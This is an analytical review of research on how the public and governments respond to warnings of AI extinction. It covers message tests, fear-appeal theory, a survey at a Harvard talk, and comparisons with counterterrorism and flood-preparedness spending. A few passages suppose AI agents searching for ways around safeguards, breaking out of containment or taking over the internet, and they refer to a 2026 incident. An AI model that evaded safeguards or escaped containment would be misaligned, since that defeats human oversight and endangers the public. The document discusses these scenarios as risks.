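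The method only ranks messages against each other, so a message can finish last and still move some people to act. The study had no control group that read nothing, and participants didn't have to sign a petition or write a letter. Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about extinction. A single unpopular message ("AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore") pulled down the average for the mental health theme, which shows how much the choice of messages can matter.

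Two findings complicate the advice to avoid talking about catastrophe. Weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, outscored inequality and mental health as a theme, even though those are far closer to daily life, so scale and fear can't be the only reasons extinction messages do poorly. And although jobs was the winning theme, people in focus groups who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected their own employment to politics, since many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs may therefore win an on-screen comparison but lead readers to attend to their own careers rather than to politics.

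Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. Their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They have a professional interest in showing that the choice of message matters. They are not trying to discredit extinction warnings, and in a footnote they count themselves among the people moved to action by "early warnings of mortal danger". They hope that rules prompted by everyday harms will also reduce catastrophic risk, for example by requiring independent audits and testing before release.

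### Three proposed reasons for avoidance

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction messages performed poorly. They acknowledge that they inferred all three from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues' first argument is that people avoid thoughts of their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality cause anxiety, which people relieve by dismissing the message or clinging to their existing beliefs. They cite research on conversations about cancer and on advertising. The theory is less secure than they suggest, since Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce one of its best-known effects, although the theory's defenders dispute the project's analysis. It also fits poorly with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which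 headlines about human extinction made readers slightly more likely to believe in the danger. And if reminders of death do make people cling to their existing beliefs, those who already distrust technology companies might become more hostile to AI.

Their next explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. If a quantity doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three years. Someone who assumes it grows by the same amount every four months will expect it to grow only fourfold in a year and tenfold in three. Experiments have found this error even among highly educated people. It could explain why warnings about rapid self-improvement feel unrealistic, but it doesn't apply to warnings that don't depend on speed. The explanation also assumes that AI will keep growing exponentially, which is part of what people dispute. When Severin Field gave AI experts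 a forecast of this kind to read, one who understood exponential growth but doubted it would continue objected that the same reasoning applied to computer chips would eventually yield transistors smaller than physics allows.

The last explanation is that an AI takeover has no connection to anyone's own life. It draws on the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better if they have related it to themselves. That finding is only about memory. People can remember a message without accepting it, and accept it without acting on it.

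*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the broader idea on two subjects other than AI risk. Its software asked participants about their lives, then helped them write a story in which cuts to science funding delayed their medical appointment or a cyberattack on satellites disrupted their day. For comparison, some participants read an expert's story on the same subject, and others used the software to write about something unrelated. In both experiments (1,007 and 894 participants), writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations.

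The effect on opinions about policy varied much more. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert's story. Support for science funding rose by only 0.16, and the change compared with unrelated writing was too small to distinguish from zero. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a similar limit in a randomised test on climate change, in which a letter from a parent's own future child was not meaningfully more effective than one from an unspecified person in the future. A personal link seems to make a distant danger feel nearer, but it doesn't reliably change what people want done.

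Trippenbach and colleagues address an obvious counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which depicted nuclear war and affected both opinion and policy. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions of people still remembered bombed cities. This is plausible, and it implies that the public's response to extinction warnings could change once people can connect the warnings to an event.

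### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, responded to questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous survey answers from before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

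Respondents twice estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. They chose among seven ranges, and the median answer moved up one range, from 40–60 per cent (midpoint 50) to 60–80 per cent (midpoint 70). The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

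| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most. The apparent reversal among experts consists of two people, so it is very weak evidence that expertise protects anyone from persuasion.

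Kestin and Soares report that the data are 3,734 times more likely if upward moves were as common as observed than if upward and downward moves were equally likely. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the shift, but this doesn't show that the arguments caused it. People who have just heard a speaker's plea may give the answer he hopes for, even anonymously, and people he annoyed may have left without completing the second survey. The organisers could have created a comparison group by allocating seats by lottery and surveying the people who missed out.

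The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their median estimate of the risk was 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers in 2023, though the questions were worded differently and only the audience was told to assume unimpeded development. The study is useful evidence that an hour of argument can leave interested people more worried, and that they don't necessarily recoil from a message about everyone dying. It is much weaker evidence about people who would never attend such a talk.

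### Fear without a remedy

An older account of why frightening messages fail is not specifically about death. Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that describes a threat in order to change behaviour. According to protection motivation theory, people who receive one assess the threat, including how severe it is, how exposed they are and what they gain by ignoring it. They also assess the proposed remedy, considering whether it would work, whether they could carry it out and how much trouble or expense it would involve.

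Kim Witte's extended parallel process model of 1992, summarised in *The Social and Psychological Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (2019), uses these judgements to predict how people respond to a warning. If the threat seems small, people stop thinking about the message. If it seems large, they tend to follow the advice when the remedy seems good and reject it when the remedy seems useless. For example, a smoker who reads about lung cancer and gets the number of a clinic that helps people quit may call it, but one who believes that quitting is impossible may decide that doctors exaggerate. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) notes that empirical work found no clear proof of the model, although scholars agree that perceptions of threat and of the ability to cope both affect persuasion.

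Warnings of extinction by AI fit the unfavourable case rather well, because the threat could hardly be larger and most people can do little about it. Researchers could test this explanation against the competing one from terror management theory by giving four groups a severe or a mild warning, each with or without a believable remedy, such as a treaty with inspections and a way to support it. Adding a remedy should make the severe warning much more effective if the lack of one is the problem. If the problem is instead the thought of death, people should avoid the message even when it includes a remedy.

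None of the experiments on AI catastrophe discussed here has this design. *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (2026) applies protection motivation theory to AI, but it studies students' willingness to check what a chatbot has written. Chatbot errors are an everyday risk, and checking for them is an easy remedy.

An experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers a hint of how warnings affect readers, though it mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views. Such language had little or no immediate effect. In a separate "Doomsday" condition, 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms. Afterwards, they took a worse view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could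 make AI safe. The Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a change than no change, were about 147,000 for societal impact and 37 for testing. The result on the danger of losing control of AI was inconclusive.

If the fall in confidence is real, the articles both made readers more afraid and weakened their faith in one of the main remedies, a combination that leads to avoidance in Witte's model. The evidence for the fall is weaker than the Bayes factor suggests. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the later questions may have invited more doubt. They also measured the change only within this group, without subtracting any change among people who had read neutral texts.

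Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for safe AI, reports a more encouraging result from a pilot study. After about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks, 79 per cent of participants said they were more concerned and 80 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that frightened people reject a proposed remedy. But participants were judging for themselves how their views had changed, and many could probably guess which answer Wilson wanted. Supporting a regulation in a survey also takes little effort, whereas most research on fear appeals concerns things people have to do themselves, such as giving up cigarettes.

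### Messengers, parties and time

Polls suggest that the public distrusts AI executives, so it might matter a great deal who delivers a warning, but there is little evidence on this. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly gave AI experts one of four texts: an explanation of the risk by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; an essay by Bill Joy on the dangers of other technologies; a dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner; or a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, but their opinions about the risk hardly changed, and Field found no significant difference between the texts' effects on those opinions.

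Field took this as a sign that experts hold firm and coherent worldviews, but the study may equally have been too small to detect an effect. Of 111 participants, 87 reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, researchers can reliably detect only differences of around 0.8 standard deviations or more, more than twice the gain in closeness that Ashkinaze and colleagues got from a personal story. A brief text would have to be extremely persuasive to affect professionals that much.

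Researchers have tested the effect of expert consensus even less. In Trippenbach and colleagues' survey, messages that appealed to consensus did worse than messages about tangible risks. But the survey compared short slogans, and it did not establish whether people change their minds when they learn how many scientists are worried.

The most recent evidence on partisanship comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. Engagious tested messages on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July and August 2026, soon after the Hugging Face break-in. It reports that one narrative supporting safety rules worked with all four groups. The narrative begins with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children,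 moves on to the break-in, and ends with future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small and too carefully selected to show how common a reaction is, and these ones ended before Donald Trump called the extinction risk a hoax.

Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, Field, and Kestin and Soares all measured opinions in a single session, so their studies don't show how long any effect lasts. A reader who moves a quarter of a point on a scale after five headlines may move back later the same day. But small effects could also accumulate in people who see such headlines every week for years, as many people now do. To find out, researchers would have to contact the same participants again after a month or two, and preferably check whether any of them had joined a group, given money or written to a legislator.

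### Extinction messages after the summer of 2026

Trippenbach and colleagues published their argument in November 2025. Within a year, the response to Jacob Coxon's resignation, in Congress and elsewhere, had shown that warnings of extinction can win attention and sometimes support from people with power. Their claim about "failing to mobilise" no longer holds if it means that nobody important responds.

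But Trippenbach and colleagues were writing about the general public, and the claim has held up better there. The most visible popular movement of 2026 opposed data centres, and its supporters mostly cited concrete, local grievances, the kind the message test would have led a campaigner to choose.

It is also impossible to say how much of the autumn's alarm the warnings themselves caused. Coxon resigned after the Hugging Face break-in, so people who heard his warning may already have had an example in mind. By Trippenbach and colleagues' reasoning about Hiroshima, that should have made an extinction message more persuasive than it was in October 2025. They could test this fairly cheaply by showing a new sample the same 18 messages, along with a few that mention the break-in. If existential risk still came last, the subject itself would probably be the problem. If it did better, its low score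 in 2025 would seem more likely to be due to the lack of any such incident at the time.

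## Terrorism and natural hazards: how societies respond to rare disasters

Surveys and experiments capture what people say about catastrophic risk, but terrorism and natural hazards have left a longer record of what voters and governments do about it. Terrorists killed 172 people on American soil from 2002 to 2017, according to the libertarian Cato Institute's *Counter Terrorism Spending*, while Hurricane Katrina alone killed more than a thousand in 2005. Yet the United States spent heavily on preventing terrorism and, at least until Katrina, rather little on preparing for floods. Measured by deaths, it seems to have overreacted to terrorism and neglected floods. A comparison with AI can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on which danger an author picks.

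### Dread and neglected probabilities

People judge hazards by more than expected deaths. In research he summarised in 1987, the psychologist Paul Slovic asked people to rate dozens of activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new or controllable they seemed. Two factors explained most of the variation in the ratings. One was dread, which combined lack of control, fatal consequences and the potential to kill many people at once. The other was how unfamiliar the hazard seemed to the public and to scientists. People wanted stricter government regulation of the hazards they dreaded more, whereas experts' ratings of risk followed the number of deaths more closely.

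Terrorism evokes dread because attackers pick victims who can do little to protect themselves. An AI catastrophe, as those who warn of it describe it, should also evoke dread and leave people with little means of protecting themselves. Slovic's work suggests that there would be strong support for regulating AI, and polls have found it. But people can dread something and want strict rules for it even if they seldom think about it.

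The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argued in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* that people overreact to dangers that stir strong emotions because they focus on how bad the outcome would be and overlook how likely it is. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports two experiments that show this. In one, people who read a vivid description of the cancer that arsenic in drinking water can cause would pay no more to eliminate the risk when it was ten times higher. In the other, people wanted the same payment for accepting a painful but harmless electric shock whether its probability was 1 per cent or 100 per cent.

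Ordinary theories of choice do not easily explain this. Sunstein and Zeckhauser point out in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that prospect theory, the best-known account of how people weigh odds, gives no reason to expect those weights to change dramatically with the description of a risk. Fear can also be specific to one kind of risk. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) reports a November 2001 survey in which 973 Americans estimated their chances of various misfortunes over the following year. People living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center gave higher estimates than people farther away for terrorism, but not for routine risks such as violent crime.

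Alarm about AI may not have the same explanation. Participants in the arsenic and shock experiments knew the probability of harm and ignored it, whereas people don't know the probability of an AI catastrophe and have to guess. Sunstein (2002) notes that most research on mental shortcuts concerns this second situation. A frightened voter may be neglecting the probability, or may have heard a scientist put it above 10 per cent and believed it.

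### What counterterrorism spending has to prevent

In the decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001, annual American spending on domestic counterterrorism rose by about $75 billion, from a base of about $25 billion. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart asked how much terrorism the extra money would have to stop in order to pay for itself. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, calculate the benefit of a security measure by multiplying the probability of a successful attack, the losses it would cause and the share of the risk that the measure removes. Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives a break-even point:

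attacks per year = annual security cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

They assumed that the new spending removed 45 per cent of the risk, while older measures and a more watchful public removed another 50 per cent. If each attack causes $100 million in damage, the break-even point is $75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 attacks a year, more than four a day. This is the number of attacks that would otherwise succeed, and preventing 45 per cent of them, or 750, would cover the cost. The article instead treats all 1,667 as attacks the spending must stop.

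Mueller and Stewart (2014) draw this distinction properly in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, and assume that the new money removes 50 per cent of the risk. The last column below comes from dividing $75 billion by the loss.

| Size of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks without any security measures | Attacks the new spending must avert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | 150 a year |
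| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | 15 a year |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years | 1 every 2.7 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years | 1 every 67 years |

The known plots fall far short of the upper rows. Mueller and Stewart count 54 cases in twelve years in which Islamist terrorists planned or committed violence inside the United States, killing 19 people in total. Cato Institute (2022) reaches a similar result by counting lives. It values each life saved from terrorism at $15 million, a generous figure from a government study, and finds that domestic counterterrorism would have to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year to justify its cost. Islamist terrorists had killed about five people a year since 2001, and far-right and racist terrorists had killed seven or eight.

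Some measures could be justified under the formula. The FBI spent about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism, which would pay for itself if it removed 90 per cent of the risk and an attack on the scale of 11 September would otherwise happen once every 60 years. Stronger cockpit doors also look worthwhile. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's counterterrorism effort, but Mueller and Stewart think they barely reduce the risk.

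### The defence of high spending

An obvious objection is that few people died because the security worked, which would make it misleading to compare 4,800 deaths without the measures to a dozen with them. Mueller and Stewart answer that there were also few plots in the months after September 2001, before most of the new measures existed, and that a determined terrorist who finds one target guarded can attack another. When the Washington Post's Dana Priest asked officials for examples of the secret successes they often mentioned, she received none. This evidence makes a large hidden effect unlikely, but nobody can count the would-be attackers who were deterred.

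Defenders can also argue that deaths are a poor measure of what terrorism costs. Of the $200 billion lost on 11 September and afterwards, deaths account for about $20 billion and physical damage for $30 billion. Most of the rest came from cancelled travel and lost business. The break-even calculation already includes these indirect losses but leaves out the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. If better security could prevent an attack that leads to another such war, the security would be worth far more than the table implies. Mueller and Stewart accept this reasoning but observe that after 2001 the United States paid for both the security and the wars.

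Sunstein accepts that public fear is itself a harm, so a government may reasonably spend money to reduce even unjustified fear if the benefits are large enough. Mueller and Stewart want officials to save as many lives as they can with the money available, however people feel. Their figures support both positions. Fear of flying and the nuisance of extra screening led many Americans to drive instead, which caused an estimated 2,300 additional road deaths by the end of 2003. Reassuring passengers would have prevented some of those deaths, but longer airport queues caused others.

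Politicians had strong reasons to spend on security, whatever its merits. Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist James Fallows, who observed that a politician who supports more security can never be proved wrong, because he can say that the measures worked if no attack follows and that they did not go far enough if one does. Anyone who wants to spend less is blamed for the next attack. In 2008 the Secretary of Homeland Security called the struggle against terrorism a "significant existential" one, the kind of claim that students of securitisation look for. Mueller and Stewart suspect that leaders overestimate the political danger of restraint. Ronald Reagan, for example, withdrew American troops from Lebanon after a bombing killed 241 of them in 1983, and he won re-election in 1984.

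### Voters and the flood that has not come

Politicians may gain few votes by preparing for natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 American counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person won the party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The study found no detectable electoral benefit from spending on preparedness, such as flood protection or plans for earthquakes.

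Preparedness was nevertheless a very good investment. They estimate that a 1 per cent increase in spending cost $6.7 million and prevented $49.4 million in damage during one four-year election cycle, a return of $7.37 on each dollar. Including later years, and allowing for interest and defences that wear out, they estimate a total return of about $15 on each dollar. That is an average over past projects, and the next dollar would probably prevent less damage because governments tend to do the most urgent work first. But the return could fall a long way and still exceed the cost.

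In the years before the 1988 election, the federal government spent 28 cents on disaster preparedness for every dollar it spent on relief. By the 1996 election, this had fallen to about 3 cents. Federal emergency officials told Healy and Malhotra that spending had shifted toward relief partly because critics complained about failures to help the victims of disasters such as Hurricane Andrew in 1992. Preparedness spending per person then fell from $1.59 before the 2000 election to 53 cents before the 2004 election, not counting grants to fire departments that mostly concerned terrorism. Healy and Malhotra think the government's new focus on terrorism explains this later fall. If so, an overreaction to terrorism may well have worsened the neglect of preparation for natural disasters.

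Healy and Malhotra's tests rule out some explanations for why the same voters tolerate airport queues and ignore levees. Voters did not simply forget everything before election year, since they rewarded relief from earlier years about as much as recent relief. They rewarded money paid directly to individuals. Relief for public purposes, such as clearing debris, won no votes either. Airport security pays passengers nothing, but they see it every time they fly. Terrorism also involves an enemy whom the police can arrest in front of cameras, whereas a levee that holds back a flood gets no news coverage.

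Other researchers are less pessimistic about voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that legislators underestimate how much the public cares about preparing. Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino's research, described in WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), suggests that people oppose spending on preparedness because they are uninformed or misinformed about its advantages over relief, not because they lack experience of disasters. These results are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's, because people may tell a researcher that preparedness matters and still not vote for the politicians who funded it. Wide support for AI safety standards may not turn into votes either, since legislators who impose them can't show voters the catastrophe they prevented.

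### How long a disaster stays in mind

Flood insurance is a good measure of worry because people have to pay for it every year. In the United States, the federal government sets the price and barely changes it after a flood. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked policies across the country and found that the share of homeowners with cover rose by up to 9 per cent in flooded communities, then declined steadily until, after nine years, he could no longer detect an effect. Homeowners could already look up decades of flood records and detailed maps, so one more flood gave them little new information. They may have forgotten earlier floods, or people who had never seen one may have moved in.

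Communities that were not flooded also bought more insurance if they shared a local television market with a flooded one, although the increase was a third as large as in the flooded community. The increase was no larger in places whose flood history resembled the flooded community's, where the news should have mattered more. People seem to have reacted to the television pictures rather than to what the flood implied about their own risk.

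The decline isn't universal. *Learning from experience* (Petkov and Ortega, 2025) found that after one large flood, the rise in insurance vanished within three years inside the official flood zone but lasted just outside it. One plausible reason is that people inside the zone already knew they were at risk, while those just outside learned it from the flood.

Political scientists call a sudden, visible harm that draws attention to a problem a focusing event. Hurricane Katrina was a clear example. Experts had called the levees in California's Central Valley a time bomb in January 2005, but the state's voters approved $4.1 billion of bonds for flood control only in 2006, after seeing New Orleans under water. Congress also reorganised the federal emergency agency and paid for levees that year. Concern then faded in New Orleans itself. Healy and Malhotra cite a late-2006 poll in which 30 per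 cent of residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two rebuilding priorities. In mid-2008 only 2 per cent named flood protection as the top concern. The second question was stricter, which explains some of the fall, but surely not all of it.

Thomas Birkland, who did much to develop the idea of focusing events, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the 1990s. He found that an event is most likely to change policy when organised groups are ready to use it. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a deadlock in Congress that had lasted more than a decade, and Congress passed an oil pollution law within 18 months. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the two entrenched camps in the nuclear debate drew different lessons from it.

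Even after a law passes, the work it requires may not be finished. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a large project to strengthen the levees. The completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was incomplete when Katrina arrived. Measures that need approval every year depend on attention that will probably fade. Bonds, standing agencies and insurance that renews automatically are more likely to survive because someone has to act to stop them.

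Like the oil spill, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was sudden and widely reported, and it came when campaigners had proposals ready. But it injured nobody, and AI has two entrenched camps of its own, so Three Mile Island is the closer parallel. Slovic used that accident to show that a mishap with few or no victims can still have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign that experts do not control a technology.

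### What false alarms do

People who warn of disasters often worry that false alarms will make the public ignore later warnings, and research partly supports this concern. In 1996 officials ordered the South Carolina coast to evacuate before Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, both of which came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents and found that the first false alarm had little influence on whether people left the second time. But in 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a higher share of recent warnings had been false. Expected deaths rose by 12 to 29 per cent for each standard deviation increase in that share.

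The difference may be that people can see when a hurricane narrowly misses them. Residents who evacuate can watch it hit the next state and conclude that the warning was sensible. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings at the time were false alarms, usually with no near miss to see. Terrorism warnings after 2001 were more like tornado warnings. In 2004 the Attorney General announced that al-Qaeda's preparations for an attack on the United States within months were 90 per cent complete. No attack came, and officials seldom explained such warnings afterwards. Mueller and Stewart complain that nobody held the officials to account.

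Some warnings about AI are easier to disprove than others. Dario Amodei's suggestion that a swarm of agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months will be easy to check by the autumn of 2027. Jacob Coxon's talk of death "by the end of the decade" will look like a false alarm if people are still alive in 2030. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent is harder to disprove, because a one-in-ten danger should fail to occur nine times out of ten, but the public may not accept that distinction.

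### Disasters that have never happened

People have experienced floods and bombings, but not the rarest catastrophes. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that this lack of experience leads societies to neglect them. His title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, by each taking too much. As CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* explains, societies can overcome that problem by learning from experience to act together. They cannot learn this way from an event that happens once or never.

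Wiener gives three reasons for the neglect. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, and these risks have none. They also grow numb as the number of victims rises, so a billion deaths do not feel a thousand times worse than a million. The third reason is that the threat of punishment or lawsuits deters people less when a disaster might destroy the courts. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) draws on the journalist Bryan Walsh to make a point similar to the first. It argues that people rely on emotional memories to assess danger and have no such memories of civilisation ending.

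Wiener expects experts to be more worried than the public about such risks, the reverse of the usual pattern. AI fits this only in part. Between a quarter and two-fifths of Americans choose the stronger answers when pollsters ask about extinction, so they do not seem calmer than researchers whose median estimate was 5 per cent. His prediction fits priorities better, since expecting extinction barely changed how voters ranked AI. Fiction may explain why people worry about AI without making it a priority, because films can make a danger easy to picture without persuading anyone to plan for it. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, observe that science fiction popularised the idea of AI destroying humanity before scholars examined it, and that sensational coverage put some academics off.

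Wiener argues that the best reason to act early against a catastrophic risk is that society cannot learn about it by trial and error, not merely that the risk is uncertain. By contrast, a town that underestimates its river can build a higher wall after the first flood. The argument is strongest if an AI catastrophe would come without smaller failures first. The break-in of July 2026 was a smaller failure, and companies and governments can learn from it. Wiener also warns that precautions against one catastrophe can increase the chance of another. For instance, halting AI might delay defences against a pandemic.

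### Comparing AI with both fields

Few authors have compared responses to AI with responses to terrorism or natural hazards in any detail. Critch and Krueger list AI with bioterrorism, climate change and nuclear winter as possible causes of human extinction. They quote Jason Matheny, who wrote in 2007 that policymakers rarely plan beyond the current administration and that nobody who pays to reduce the risk of extinction gets a noticeable personal benefit. Healy and Malhotra later reached a similar conclusion about levees.

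Critch and Krueger also use natural hazards as a baseline. Under a rule devised by the mathematician Laplace, an event that has not occurred in *n* trials has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of occurring in the next. Humanity has survived the last 100 centuries, so a rough upper limit on the chance that nature wipes people out this century is 1/102, or about 1 per cent. Critch and Krueger conclude that if humans go extinct soon, human activity will almost certainly be the cause. The rule is no help with AI, because there have been no centuries with superhuman AI. Setting *n* = 0 gives 50 per cent, which reflects only the absence of data.

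In 2025 the economist Charles Jones compared AI risk more directly with the Covid-19 pandemic. He estimated that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its annual output during the pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. Many experts think that AI is at least that dangerous over the next decade, so he argued that a comparable effort could be worthwhile. The weak point of the comparison is that the figure for AI rests on expert opinion, whereas epidemiologists could estimate the death rate from Covid-19 by counting patients.

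Lessons from terrorism and natural hazards are similarly hard to apply to AI. Terrorism and floods both have a historical record, which insurers can use to price flood risk, but only terrorism involves an enemy. An AI catastrophe has no precedent or agreed probability, and only some scenarios involve an enemy. A group that used AI to make a pathogen would be a terrorist threat, and police work would be part of the response. Loss of control is more like an accident, except that capable AI agents might search for ways around safeguards, as terrorists do.

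The result of Mueller and Stewart's formula depends heavily on the missing probability. Suppose the United States spent the same $75 billion a year on preventing an AI catastrophe that would kill all of its roughly 340 million people. At $6.5 million per life, the middle of Mueller and Stewart's ordinary range, the loss would be about $2,200 trillion. If the spending removed 10 per cent of the risk, much less than they assume for counterterrorism, it would break even at an annual probability of $75 billion ÷ ($2,200 trillion × 0.1), or about 1 in 2,900.

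| Assumed chance of catastrophe each year | Expected benefit a year | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.2 billion | −$75 billion |
| 1 in 2,000 | $110 billion | +$35 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $2,200 billion | +$2,125 billion |

The middle row spreads the researchers' median of 5 per cent evenly over a century, although their survey set no such period and its question also covered disempowerment. The last row is close to Hubinger's estimate. Someone who regards the recent incidents as ordinary engineering failures might choose the first row. People who choose different rows could agree on the formula and the value of a life and still disagree about whether the programme is worth its cost.

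The share of risk removed matters just as much, because the formula multiplies the two. If the money removed only 1 per cent of the risk, the benefit in the middle row would fall to $11 billion, less than the programme costs. A person can therefore take the danger seriously and still oppose the programme because nobody knows what would reduce the risk. The last row is also less reliable than it appears, because economists derive the value of a life from what people pay to avoid small risks. At a risk of 1 in 100, that value implies an expected loss of $65,000 per person a year. Many people earn less than that, so the figure can't describe what they would pay.

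Mueller and Stewart would probably distrust this exercise. They criticise officials who imagine the worst outcome and act as if it were certain, and a large enough loss will justify almost any expense at almost any probability. Counting the other eight billion people, or future generations, would make the break-even probability tiny. But refusing to multiply a loss by a small probability is no better than ignoring the probability, and their own table includes the nuclear bomb. They argue that anyone who fears one extreme event, such as a nuclear bombing, should pay for measures against that event and not for security in general. This advice applies well to AI, where it would favour, say, better containment of agents during tests over a large budget with a vague purpose.

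*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2014) shows that when society faces several possible catastrophes, preventing all of them can be a mistake even if each programme passes a cost-benefit test by itself. Each programme leaves people with less money, which makes the next sacrifice more painful. A favourable result for AI therefore does not settle how much to spend, since programmes against pandemics and nuclear war may pass the same test.

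### Attention since the summer of 2026

If AI followed the pattern of floods, concern would have jumped after the July break-in and then begun to fade. The evidence for the jump is mixed. AI rose sharply among the priorities in Navigator's polls, but Americans' expectations of how it would affect their own daily lives hardly changed. The break-in directly harmed almost no one, so nearly all of the public is like the television viewers in Gallagher's study, who reacted much less than people whose own towns had flooded.

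Concern had not clearly faded by November, but four months is far too short to tell whether it will last. Heads of state, scientists and company leaders were still issuing appeals, and voters were still thinking about data centres. Flood insurance take-up takes years to fall back to its old level after a flood, and in New Orleans repairing the levees was still a leading concern more than a year after Katrina. There has also been no quiet period to observe, because Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay revived the story within weeks. Gallagher found that a second flood produces the same rise and fall as the first, so a run of incidents could keep concern high without making it permanent. A better test would be to repeat Navigator's question after six months or a year without an AI system breaking out of containment.

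## Ridicule, hostility and reasoned dissent in public statements

Within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, prominent people had called warnings like his a hoax, a political operation, a threat to America's lead over China and a distraction from harms that AI already causes. Others had long argued, on technical grounds, that people will be able to keep AI under control. These replies share little except their target, so someone who rejects one may still have to answer another.

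### What the replies do

Some replies simply mock the warnings. On 14 September Donald Trump phoned into a technology conference in Los Angeles and assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) takes its title from a post Trump wrote about himself the same day. The word "doomer" is often used mockingly too, though it can accompany an argument. In April 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, described "the Doomers" as people with a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity", according to TechRadar's *'This is not fun and games…'*. He also made fun of the opposite extreme, people who expect everyone to live by the beach and paint watercolours, and complained that extreme predictions about AI had not come true.

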